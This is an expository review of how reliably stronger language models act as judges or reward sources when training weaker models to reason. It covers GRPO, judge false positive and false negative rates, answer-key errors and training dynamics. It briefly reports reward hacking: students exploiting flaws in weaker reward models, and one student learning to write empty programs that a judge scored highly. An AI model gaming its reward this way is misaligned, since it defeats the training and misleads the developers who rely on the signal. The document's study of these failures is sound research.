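# How reliable stronger models are as reward sources for training weaker models to reason

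## How a stronger model supplies rewards to a weaker one

Language models get better at mathematics, science and programming partly through practice. The model writes solutions to a problem, a checker scores them, and a training algorithm makes the model more likely to write solutions like those that scored well. The checker can be a few lines of code that compare the final answer with a reference, or a second language model, usually a more capable one. When the checker is a stronger model, it is called the teacher, and its judgements, probabilities or worked solutions supply the signal that trains the weaker model, called the student.

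A teacher may be wrong or unsure on hard problems, where the student has the most to learn, and the teacher's errors then enter the student's training. How much harm they do depends on the kind of signal the teacher gives and on the formula that converts it into an update.

### The training loop

*Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a school math problem as an example. Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting and worked 50 minutes yesterday. How much did she earn? Fifty minutes is 5/6 of an hour, so she earned 5/6 of $12, which is $10.

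Suppose the student is shaky on fractions. It writes eight complete solutions (rollouts), which differ because it writes one token (word fragment) at a time and picks each partly by chance. Two rollouts convert the minutes properly and end at $10. Three treat 50 minutes as half an hour and end at $6, two multiply 12 by 50 and end at $600, and one reaches the length limit before giving an answer. The two correct rollouts get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the student so that the tokens in the rewarded rollouts become more likely in that context and the tokens in the others less likely. After many rounds on many problems, a student that got such questions right one time in four may get them right nearly always. The student is never shown a correct solution, so it can only learn to do more often what it already does occasionally.

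Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most common algorithm for this, sets the size of each push by comparing a rollout with the others for the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage. With two rewards of 1 and six of 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, whether or not the step it belongs to is sensible. Correct rollouts get a larger advantage when they are rare. If six of the eight had been correct, each would have received only +0.58.

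If all eight rollouts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from the problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, notes that such groups are common even when the checker is always right.

### Why use a teacher at all

A short program can score the babysitting problem against an answer key (the reference answer, here $10), so it doesn't need a teacher. But many problems developers want models to reason about have no key, or have one that a program cannot apply. Gupta and Joshi describe how this kind of training has spread to medicine, science and open-ended writing, where a model assigns the reward by applying a scoring guide. Even in mathematics, a program that compares strings will treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers.

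An answer key also doesn't cover the working. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of how developers train AI agents, points out that rewards for the final answer bypass the intermediate steps completely. A rollout that divides 50 by 5 and never uses the hourly wage also arrives at $10, and GRPO would reinforce every token of it. A teacher that reads the steps could withhold the reward.

People could read the steps too, but not at the volume this training requires. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA trained one reasoning model on 256 problems per update, with 16 solutions (rollouts) for each problem. One update therefore produced 4,096 solutions to score, each up to 131,072 tokens long. NVIDIA kept the version from the 80th update, by which point the model had produced about 328,000 solutions.

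It is less clear whether a model's verdicts can replace the answer key outright. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested this fairly directly by converting a language model into a judge that outputs probabilities, calibrating it on about a hundred labelled examples, and using it as the reward without showing it any reference answers. Overall, the student gained as much from the judge as from the answer key. On 1,758 training problems that the student mostly failed at the outset, where a teacher would be most useful, the judge's rewards still helped, but less than the key did.

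### What the teacher can supply

| Signal | What the teacher does | What has to be true of the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on a solution | Reads a rollout and calls it right or wrong, or scores it | It can tell good solutions from bad ones, including bad ones in the student's style |
| Answer key | Solves the problem itself; a program then compares rollouts with its answer | It usually solves the problem, and does not keep making the same mistake |
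| Probability for each token | Reads a rollout and reports how likely it would have been to write each token | Its probabilities stay sensible after text it would not have written |
| Written solution | Writes out a solution for the student to imitate | The solution is right, and the student is able to absorb it |

Zhang and colleagues used a teacher model to produce the answer key. They sampled several answers per question from the teacher at low randomness settings and accepted an answer as correct if it made up more than 70% of the sample. If no answer did, they counted the question as one the teacher could not solve.

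Token probabilities provide feedback on each token rather than on the whole rollout. When the student writes "50 minutes is half an hour", a competent teacher gives "half" a low probability at that point, and training can make that one word less likely. In this method, usually called on-policy distillation, the student writes a rollout and the teacher scores each token given the prefix, the part of the rollout already written. Imitating written solutions involves no rollouts and, strictly, no reward. It gives the student complete correct solutions that it might never have found alone, but no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

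### Errors in two directions

A false positive is a wrong solution that the checker rewards, and a false negative is a correct solution that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi define the false positive rate as a share of all wrong solutions and the false negative rate as a share of all correct ones.

In the babysitting example, if the teacher wrongly accepts one of the $6 solutions, three rollouts are rewarded and each gets +1.29. The wrong solution's score rises from −0.58 to +1.29, so training reinforces it as strongly as the two correct ones. If the teacher instead rejects one of the $10 solutions, the other rises to +2.65 and the rejected one drops to −0.38, so training discourages a correct solution. A wrong answer key causes both problems at once. With $6 as the key, all three $6 solutions get +1.29 and both correct ones get −0.77.

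A teacher's error rate can be misleading when the student is weak. If the student solves one problem in twenty and the teacher rewards 10% of wrong solutions, then out of 1,000 rollouts, 95 wrong ones earn the reward, compared with at most 50 correct ones.

What counts as an error also depends on what the reward is meant to measure. The rollout that divided 50 by 5 is correct if only the answer matters, but Gupta and Joshi observe that rewarding it is a false positive if the reward should reflect valid reasoning.

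### Solving, judging and teaching

People usually call one model stronger than another when it solves more problems. The stronger model may still grade poorly, or a student may learn little from it.

Zhang and colleagues argue that asking a teacher directly whether an answer is right is unreliable, because developers train these models mainly to produce text, not to assess it. They therefore took a vote among the teacher's own answers, which relies on its ability to solve problems.

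Even accurate grading may be of little use in training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures accuracy and usefulness separately, in medicine and science, with students of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters. Its two judges are GPT-OSS-20B, which is far larger than the students, and a model with only 3 billion parameters. The study tracks, among other things, how often a judge gives two rollouts the same score. If six of eight rollouts get 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, then 15 of the 28 possible pairs are ties, and GRPO does not favor either member of a tied pair. A judge could therefore score every solution roughly correctly and still give the student little to learn from. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* likewise cites evidence that a reward model's benchmark scores poorly predict how well a student trained on it performs.

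How well a teacher works also depends on the student. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, reviews work suggesting that a teacher very close to the student adds little, while one far ahead may favour ways of reasoning that the student cannot reach. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports a related result from training students on written solutions. When most of the solutions came from DeepSeek V4 Pro, the student's reasoning mostly stopped improving after one pass through the data. With solutions from Kimi K3, a student kept improving over several passes. NVIDIA guesses that Kimi K3 reasons more concisely and that a smaller model needs more exposure to learn this reasoning. The students were also different models, so the teacher may not explain all of the difference.

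### Where the methods came from

Using a stronger model to reward a weaker one draws on several lines of work. Zhang starts from knowledge distillation, described by Hinton and colleagues in 2015, in which a student learns from the probabilities a teacher gives to every option. These carry more information than the single right label. Imitation learning had already introduced the idea, in 2011, of asking an expert for advice on situations the learner had got itself into, and by 2024 researchers were distilling language models on text the student itself had written. The use of AI feedback in place of human feedback began with Constitutional AI in 2022, and a year later Lee and colleagues found that human raters could judge the two equally good, as Zhang and colleagues recount. Researchers were also using language models as judges in evaluation, and one survey that Gupta and Joshi discuss still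 treats the biases of such judges as a threat to evaluation, not as something a student might learn to trigger. The Tülu 3 training recipe gave rewards from checking answers their name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and DeepSeek-R1 made them popular by pairing them with GRPO.

### How developers use teachers in 2026

The most complete public accounts come from developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of these developers use several kinds of reward signal in one training pipeline.

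The weaker model usually gets written solutions first, often from another company's model. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA took mathematics and science solutions from Kimi K3, proofs from DeepSeek V4 Pro and competitive programming solutions from GLM-5.2. NVIDIA's earlier paper *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes 3.5 million programming solutions from GPT-OSS-120B, which NVIDIA filtered before use.

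A stronger model can also judge whether the weaker model's answers are correct, usually with the help of an answer key. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes using a model judge alongside conventional programs to check answers against known solutions. NVIDIA used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge for mathematics and science when it trained the reasoning model with 16 rollouts per problem. Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) describes groups of 32 rollouts and judges that return a yes or no. Z.ai also used stronger models to select training problems, keeping only those mathematics and science problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger ones, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve.

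Students have exploited judges weaker than themselves. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that in training for chat, more capable students increasingly exploited flaws in the reward model, especially when it was smaller or less capable. NVIDIA responded by building a new reward model on Nemotron 3 Ultra itself.

Rewards based on a teacher's token probabilities have become the standard way to finish training. A developer trains separate specialists in mathematics, coding, search and so on, then merges them into one student. The student writes a rollout, and the specialist for that subject scores every token. DeepSeek built V4 this way. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes four such teachers, *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) twelve, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* more than ten. One rollout per problem is enough, since each rollout is compared with the teacher and not with other rollouts. NVIDIA tried several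 per problem and saw no benefit.

Most of these teachers are no larger than their students. NVIDIA's specialists for Nemotron 3.5 Super branched off from the same checkpoint that became their student, and the teachers in *GLM-5* are the same model at earlier stages of training. Each teacher is stronger only in its own subject. The method's wide use in industry is therefore only indirect evidence about large models teaching small ones. Zhang gives Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, as an example of a large model teaching a small one.

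Developers disagree about whether to also reward the student for right answers. Xiaomi does so by default. *Motif 3* (2026) describes switching such rewards off in the merging stage, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* argues that the specialists have already absorbed them, though it concedes that the student gives up a chance to overtake its teachers. Xiaomi's results offer modest evidence that a student can overtake them. After merging, its student scored 94.1 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition against 93.9 for the best teacher, and 84.4 against 82.6 on another competition, HMMT. But it scored only 45.4 against the teacher's 51.7 on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* says the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain, but its own figures for web research and creative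 writing contradict this.

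## How often stronger models misjudge reasoning

To find out how often a judge is wrong, researchers need solutions whose correctness they already know. They have the judge mark each one correct or incorrect, and count false positives and false negatives separately.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested on a large scale how well models judge solutions without an answer key. The researchers took 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and had each of 15 models write 64 solutions per problem. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. A program compared each final answer with the published key. When it found no match, other programs and two language models checked again, in case the answer was right but oddly written. The researchers then drew eight solutions per problem from each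 model, four correct and four wrong where possible, and had all 15 models judge them.

These labels depend only on the final answer, so when a judge rejects a correct answer because the reasoning was bad, the rejection counts as a false negative.

### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor guide when most solutions are wrong. Take again the student that solves one problem in twenty. Three judges might score its 1,000 rollouts like this:

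| Judge | Correct rollouts accepted (of 50) | Wrong rollouts accepted (of 950) | Accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| Errs on 10% of each kind | 45 | 95 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Accepts 33.6% of wrong, rejects 16.2% of correct | 42 | 319 | 67% | 0.50 |

The judge that rejects everything is the most accurate, and the student would learn nothing from it. The last column gives a fairer measure, Youden's index:

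$$J = \text{share of correct solutions accepted} - \text{share of wrong solutions accepted}$$

J is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and negative for one that accepts a larger share of wrong solutions than of correct ones. Zhou and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. This is the same measure on a different scale, so a balanced accuracy of 0.75 corresponds to a J of 0.50.

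A judge's accuracy also depends on how often the student is right. If the student in the example improved until it solved 80% of the problems, the accuracy of the judge in the bottom row would rise from 67% to 80%, and the share of its rewards that went to correct solutions would rise from 12% to 91%. Its J would stay at 0.50 because the judge itself would not have improved.

Agreement with human graders has a similar flaw, because two graders who each reject 95% of solutions at random will agree about 90% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers and concluded that raw agreement, which most people use to validate judges, systematically overstates how well a judge can tell good answers from bad.

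The bottom row uses measured error rates, which Gupta and Joshi take from a study by Cai and colleagues. In that study, a language model judged solutions to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Gupta and Joshi don't name the judge, so little can be inferred from the rates about how a much stronger teacher would do. On the same problems, a program that compared answers with the answer key rejected 10.4% of correct solutions and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of 0.90.

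Model judges seem to lean towards accepting solutions, but some do not. In tests cited by Gupta and Joshi, AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematics, accepted 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones (J = 0.59). The wrong solutions were artificially corrupted, which may make their errors easier to spot than a student model's own.

Fewer trusted labels exist outside mathematics. Gupta and Joshi describe a weak judge that applied medical scoring guides with a false positive rate of 10.3% and a false negative rate of 6.8%. The rates were 19.8% and 4.4% for science guides. Both sets of rates used a panel of frontier models as the reference, so they measure how much the weak judge disagreed with strong models and can't be used to detect mistakes the strong models share.

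### Hard problems and correct solutions

Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it, and split the problems into quarters. Judges rejected correct solutions more often on harder problems, but the share of wrong solutions they caught showed no clear trend.

Gupta and Joshi report that in the study by Zhou and colleagues, the false negative rate, or the share of correct solutions judged wrong, was 0.6% on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest. These rates appear to be GPT-4o's, since Zhou and colleagues used its verdicts to analyze false negatives. If a student model found one correct solution to a hard problem in eight attempts, a judge with this error rate would reject it about half the time.

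Judges reject correct solutions partly because they solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one of the study's examples, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. After Alice's move, Bob's bag holds six balls, two of them the same color, and he has to pick one of those two, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, got this right. The judge was GPT-4o, a much stronger model. Its evaluation correctly counted six balls and two favorable ones, but then gave the answer as 1/5 and marked the solution wrong, so the smaller model received no reward.

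To see how common this is, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini read the explanations GPT-4o gave for its false negatives. On hard problems, 39.1% of the explanations contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution. Such mistakes are a major cause of false negatives, but more than half of the false negatives had another cause or a mistake that GPT-4.1-mini missed.

Comparing answers can make a judge worse than a coin toss. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always chooses the same wrong one. It then rejects every correct solution. If the wrong solutions divide evenly between the two wrong options, it accepts half of them, so its J is −0.5. Zhou and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why judges scored below chance on their hardest logic questions, some of which had only three options. They did not see the effect in mathematics, where two models are less likely to give the same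 wrong answer because there are so many possible ones.

### Strong solvers and wrong solutions

Whether a judge catches a wrong solution depends mostly on which model wrote it. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared them on problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, so the gap isn't simply a result of strong solvers failing only on harder problems.

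Weak models tend to fail in visible ways, such as by contradicting themselves, making arithmetic errors or stopping before giving an answer. Strong models are more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that omission. When GPT-4.1-mini checked nearly 99,000 wrong solutions for surface errors, it found fewer in those from stronger models.

The 17% figure comes from a judge grading a solver stronger than itself, so it does not describe a strong teacher training a weak student. The solver, Qwen3-32B, has fewer parameters than the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, but is better at math: it solved about 60% of one band of hard problems, against about 40% for the judge. Llama-3.1-8B is closer to a typical student, and the judge caught about two thirds of its errors.

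As a student model improves during training, its mistakes may become harder to see. A judge that accepts 83% of wrong solutions cannot have a J above 0.17, even if it accepts every correct one. Gupta and Joshi point out that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of solutions, and that nobody has directly measured during training how many more exploitable errors a student produces as it improves. They do cite one model that scored individual steps and became less accurate as its student learned.

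In a separate experiment, GPT-4o read solutions by two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, and discarded those it judged wrong. This filtering reduced the larger model's lead in accuracy from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5, because GPT-4o was better at removing the smaller model's errors. The experiment used 181 problems of moderate difficulty, which the models as a group solved 70 to 80% of the time.

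All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The strongest current models would solve many more of the problems, so they would probably make fewer of the errors that come from failing to solve them. The two patterns may well persist in newer models even if the figures change. Zhou and colleagues also found them in Qwen3-235B, the largest open judge they tried, and in two models that reason at length before giving a verdict. Unlike the ordinary judges, these two reasoning models caught more errors on easy problems than on hard ones.

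### Whether solving a problem is enough to judge it

Models that solve more problems are generally better judges, as one would expect if judges often work by solving the problem. Across all problems, Zhou and colleagues found a strong, nearly linear relation between how many problems a model solved and its balanced accuracy as a judge. The relation is less reassuring when the problems are broken down by difficulty.

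The correlation between solving and judging is strongest, above 0.9, on problems of medium difficulty, which 40 to 50% of attempts solved. Even there, models that solve more problems judge only slightly better. Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of these problems and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.75 (J = 0.50), while another model solved about 50% and reached 0.70 (J = 0.40).

On harder problems, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-72B both scored about 0.70 as judges, even though one solved 60% of the problems and the other 40%. The researchers suggest that neither model was good enough at such problems for the difference to matter. If so, a teacher that solves nearly all of them might judge much better, but the experiments didn't include one.

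The easy problems are the cleanest test of the claim because Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of them. Their balanced accuracy as judges still differed by about 0.1. So two models can solve the same problems without being equally good at judging other models' solutions to them. Judging also requires spotting subtle errors in plausible arguments.

A judge does not always need to solve a problem to check a solution. Anyone can check a proposed factorization by multiplying, or a proposed root of an equation by substituting it. Zhou and colleagues mention factorization as an example of a problem whose solution is easier to check than to find. This helps a judge only when the solution comes with something that is easy to check. The probability of 1/3 in the two-bags problem comes with nothing like that, so a judge has little choice but to follow the argument or work the problem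 out again.

Using a larger judge may gain little where developers most want help. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as filters for solutions. The two performed about equally well on the hardest problems, the easiest problems and solutions from strong solvers, because neither helped much. In these cases, filtering raised the share of correct solutions by at most about 10 percentage points. GPT-4o's advantage was clearest on problems of medium difficulty and on solutions from weaker models.

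How well a model judges reasoning also depends on how closely it is related to the model that produced it. Most earlier work looked at models checking their own solutions, but *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied pairings of solvers and judges. According to Zhou and colleagues' summary, judges from a different model family than the solver were particularly effective. One plausible reason is that related models make the same mistakes and are more likely to accept each other's reasoning. Judgments could therefore be less reliable when teacher and student descend from the same checkpoint, as many do in industry.

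### What an answer key changes

A judge with an answer key does not have to solve the problem itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this helps, using existing questions and a harder set created for the paper. Judges could agree well with human annotators overall and still do badly on questions they could not answer themselves. Such questions are a minority in most tests, so poor performance on them is hard to see in the average. They may be the majority in training, because developers choose problems that are hard for the student and sometimes for the teacher too.

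One proposed remedy is to show the judge a correct answer written by a person. With good reference answers, a weak judge such as Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the annotators better than a stronger judge with poorer ones. This suggests that developers can gain more by spending money on better reference answers than on a larger judge.

With an answer key, the judge has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, which can be difficult. For *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 3,989 university and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B, answered them in an average of 4,553 tokens, and human experts decided whether each response matched the reference answer. A judge has to know that NaCl and sodium chloride are the same substance, convert units and recognize rearranged formulas. It also has to reject a response that derives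 the right result but gives a different final answer.

The most accurate judge was xVerify-9B-C, a small model trained for such comparisons. Given the answer key and only the final answer from each response, it judged 89.07% of responses correctly and misjudged about one in nine. It scored 96.48% in chemistry, 91.78% in physics and 89.16% in biology. Because each of the four subjects has about 1,000 questions, these scores and the overall figure imply an accuracy of only about 79% in mathematics. Accuracy is a reasonable summary here because 45% of the responses were correct and 55% were not.

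Li and colleagues found that specialized judges were accurate overall but missed correct answers in unfamiliar forms. General models accepted more of these answers but also risked accepting more wrong ones. Developers therefore have some control over which kind of error is more common, depending on the judge they choose. The human labels also contain some error, since the annotators' agreement scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.92.

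Programs that compare answers mostly err by rejecting correct solutions. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the mathematics solutions such programs accept are correct, but on average they accept only 86 to 93% of the correct solutions, and on general science questions only 35 to 58%. Gupta and Joshi also report that *TinyV* (2025) audited about 226,000 rejected responses in training data and found that 38.5% were correct, with most of the wrongful rejections caused by differences in language, formatting or notation.

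A checking program's settings can affect how many correct answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which researchers rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms. Common checking programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, depending on the configuration. This explains why developers such as Xiaomi use a model judge alongside a program. The model can accept correct answers that the program rejects, but it may also accept wrong ones that the program would have rejected.

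A judge's skill still matters when it has an answer key. Gupta and Joshi report that general language models were about 20 percentage points less accurate on hard items than on ordinary ones, while the best systems lost 8 points.

### Judging single steps and whole proofs

Many problems ask for a proof, which has no final answer to compare with a reference. One false step can invalidate the whole proof, so the judge has to check every step, and small error rates add up. If a judge wrongly objected to 2% of valid steps, independently each time, it would accept a correct 20-step proof only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). A judge that objected less often would reject fewer correct proofs but miss more real errors.

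Researchers usually test how well a model judges reasoning by asking it to label each step or find the first error. The first error matters because later steps may follow logically from a false one, and people can reasonably disagree about whether to call those steps wrong. Asking for the error's location also reveals when a judge rejects a flawed proof only because it misunderstood a valid step, which a test of the overall verdict would count as correct.

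*Hard2Verify* (2026) is the test closest to current research-level use. To build it, people spent more than 500 hours labelling the steps of frontier models' solutions to recent, open-ended mathematics problems. It covers 29 judges, including general models that write critiques and models trained to score individual steps. Apart from a few standouts, the open models did worse than the closed ones. Most published training experiments use open models as judges, so their results may understate what the best closed judge could do with proofs.

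Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, identify failure to detect errors as the main bottleneck in grading open-ended math solutions. They run several checks on each solution and reject it if any check finds a flaw. Repeated checks help, which suggests that a judge can often recognize an error but does not reliably examine the part of the solution that contains it.

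Test sets of this kind are scarce because labelling takes experts a long time. *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, provides annotated errors for studying how well people and models detect flawed reasoning. Part of the motivation is that less capable models need to be able to check solutions written by more capable ones, the reverse of a teacher grading a student. The annotations can be used to test either a stronger or a weaker model as the checker, because they identify what is wrong with a solution as well as marking it as flawed.

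Human labels for single steps are not fully reliable either. Gupta and Joshi report errors in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large collection of human judgements on steps in mathematics solutions, so a judge that agreed with 80% of those labels could be making many mistakes or almost none.

Formal proofs can be checked without a reader judging the steps, because in a language such as Lean a small program checks each inference mechanically. However, the formal statement may not mean what the original problem meant. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five collections of formal problems that found 4,833 possible faults, 398 of which the auditors confirmed mechanically. Some statements were trivially true and others could not be proved. They also cite a system that translated answers into formal statements before proving them. About 15% of the answers it passed were wrong, so translation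 can reintroduce the errors that formal checking was meant to remove.

### When the answer key is wrong

Every error rate in this section assumes that the answer key is correct. If the key is wrong, a judge that correctly accepts a solution appears to have made a false positive. Gupta and Joshi mention a study by Zhu and colleagues, who collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong to use as faulty labels. On inspection, 16.4% of these answers were correct, because the reference was incomplete or the comparison had failed to recognize an equivalent answer. A perfect judge tested on that collection would have shown a false positive rate of 16.4%.

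In programming, the key is usually a set of tests, which can accept wrong programs and reject correct ones. The original tests for MBPP, a collection of short programming problems, accept 15.3% of one set of programs that a stricter set of tests rejects. Not all such programs are false positives. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers examined programs like these, only about half were wrong, and the stricter tests had rejected the rest by mistake.

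Larger tasks leave more room for error. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Answer keys written by models may be even less reliable. In one study that Gupta and Joshi discuss, 61.9% of the tests that models wrote for repaired code were defective and rejected the reference repair.

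Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 2% of problems and a model's mistakes are unrelated to the key's. If the model solves 80% of the problems, only the key is wrong in about 7% of the cases where the two disagree. If the model solves 98%, that share rises to about half, so always trusting the key over the model would be wrong in about half of those cases.

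*TheoPhysEval* (October 2026) tests models on unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. Chandra and colleagues first marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong, then found that these answers were right because the model had found errors in the human solutions.

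## What wrong verdicts do to the student's learning

A stronger model's verdicts can replace answer keys in training, at least for very small students. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shen, Tu and Wang (2026) trained a student with 125 million parameters to solve school math problems by writing short Python programs. The judge, Qwen3-8B, read each problem and the student's program and, without running the program, answered yes or no to whether it solved the problem. The reward was the judge's probability of "yes" divided by its combined probability of "yes" and "no", with values below 0.35 set to zero.

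Before training, the researchers showed the judge 200 pairs of the student's solutions, each pair containing one right and one wrong solution to the same problem. The right one got the higher reward in 88% of pairs. The student then began training with an accuracy of 21.8% on GSM8K, a standard set of school math problems.

| Source of the reward | Training questions | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
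| The dataset's answer keys | 7,356 | 30.5% |
| Judge's verdicts, same questions | 7,356 | 29.2% |
| Judge's verdicts, larger set | about 385,000 | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-8B's own answers as keys, given without reasoning | about 384,000 | 28.9% |
| GPT-4's worked answers as keys | about 385,000 | 36.0% |

On the same questions, the judge's rewards worked slightly worse than the answer keys. They worked better only when the judge scored rollouts on about fifty times as many questions. Rewards based on GPT-4's answers to those questions worked better still. Shen and colleagues write that their rewards beat such keys, but they did so only with a second scoring model trained on GSM8K solutions, which raised accuracy to 40.7%.

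Qwen3-8B was more useful as a judge than as a source of answers. When it answered without reasoning, its answers matched the dataset's only 49% of the time, and a student trained on them reached 28.9%. The judge did not reason either, but it was given the student's program.

The method also helped on AIME competition problems, with a student of 0.6 billion parameters and Qwen3.5-9B as the judge. The student's average score on the 2024, 2025 and 2026 competitions started at 12.4%. Training on 919 older problems left it at 12.3% with rewards from the answer keys and raised it to 13.9% with the judge's verdicts. Adding 14,110 more problems raised the score to 15.6% with the judge's verdicts alone, and to 17.5% when some rewards came from the keys. Each competition has only 30 problems, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Some of the school math runs collapsed when the judge was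 the only source of reward, because the student learned to write empty programs that the judge scored highly.

Working out how much the judge's mistakes slowed the student down requires the judge's two error rates and the formula that turns rewards into updates, because an 88% success rate at ranking pairs is not enough information on its own.

### From error rates to updates

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive the effect for GRPO in *Rate or Fate?*. They assume that errors are random, meaning that the judge accepts every correct rollout with the same probability $T$ and every wrong one with the same probability $F$, regardless of the problem or what the solution looks like. J, the measure of judge quality introduced earlier, is $T - F$.

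Under GRPO's formula for the advantage, a correct rollout in a large group has an expected advantage of $(T - m)/\sigma$, and a wrong one $(F - m)/\sigma$, where $m$ is the average reward and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. The average cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

$$\text{advantage of correct rollouts} - \text{advantage of wrong rollouts} = \frac{T - F}{\sigma} = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

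Training makes correct solutions more likely if J is positive and wrong solutions more likely if J is negative. If J is zero, correct and wrong solutions have the same expected advantage, and the student drifts.

In the babysitting example, the student was right a quarter of the time. With a perfect judge, σ is 0.433 and the gap is 1/0.433, or 2.31, which matches the difference between the +1.73 and −0.58 computed earlier. With the judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, J is 0.50 and σ rises to 0.499, so the gap falls to 1.01. Each update is still in the right direction on average, but less than half as strong.

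Rad and colleagues then follow the student over time. If $p$ is the probability that it writes a wrong solution to a given problem and $\eta$ is the learning rate, then in the simplest case

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

The last factor is zero when the student is always right or always wrong. Progress is fastest when the student is right about half the time. Even with a perfect judge, the student improves about twelve times more slowly on a problem it solves one time in twenty than on one it solves half the time.

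Rad and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a J of 0.5 doubles the number of training steps needed. The slowdown is greater on hard problems because false positives increase σ when most rollouts are wrong. For the judge above, the formula gives a slowdown of 2.3 times when the student is right 25% of the time, and 4.4 times when it is right 5% of the time.

False negatives matter most at the end of training. If the judge never rejects a correct solution, σ shrinks as the student's error rate approaches zero, which enlarges the remaining updates. The error rate is then inversely proportional to the square of training time, so reducing it tenfold multiplies total training time by about 3.2. If the judge sometimes rejects correct solutions, σ stays above zero, and the same reduction multiplies training time by ten.

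### What happens when researchers flip rewards at random

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-3B, a student with 3 billion parameters, which learned to write Python programs for 10,239 problems. Unit tests, not a stronger model, decided whether each program was correct, and the researchers then reversed some of the verdicts at random. They trained the student five times for each setting.

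| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after 1,410 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

From its starting score of 12.8%, the student improved when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero and collapsed when J was negative. The collapse was much faster than a J of −0.1 would suggest. Rad and colleagues offer a partial explanation: a failing student may write longer answers, and the training software gives zero reward to any answer it cuts off at the length limit. This adds false negatives and may push J lower.

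False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J of 0.3, as the formula predicts. If the student has a 12.8% chance of solving each problem, a judge with only false negatives produces a gap of 1.56 in a large group, while a judge with only false positives produces 0.68. The real groups had only eight rollouts, and the judge with only false negatives would leave about 73% of them without any reward. This narrows its lead but does not reverse it. Rad and colleagues link the result to their analysis of late training, but that analysis favors the judge with only false positives. The extra harm from false positives seems to come from early training, when most programs are wrong.

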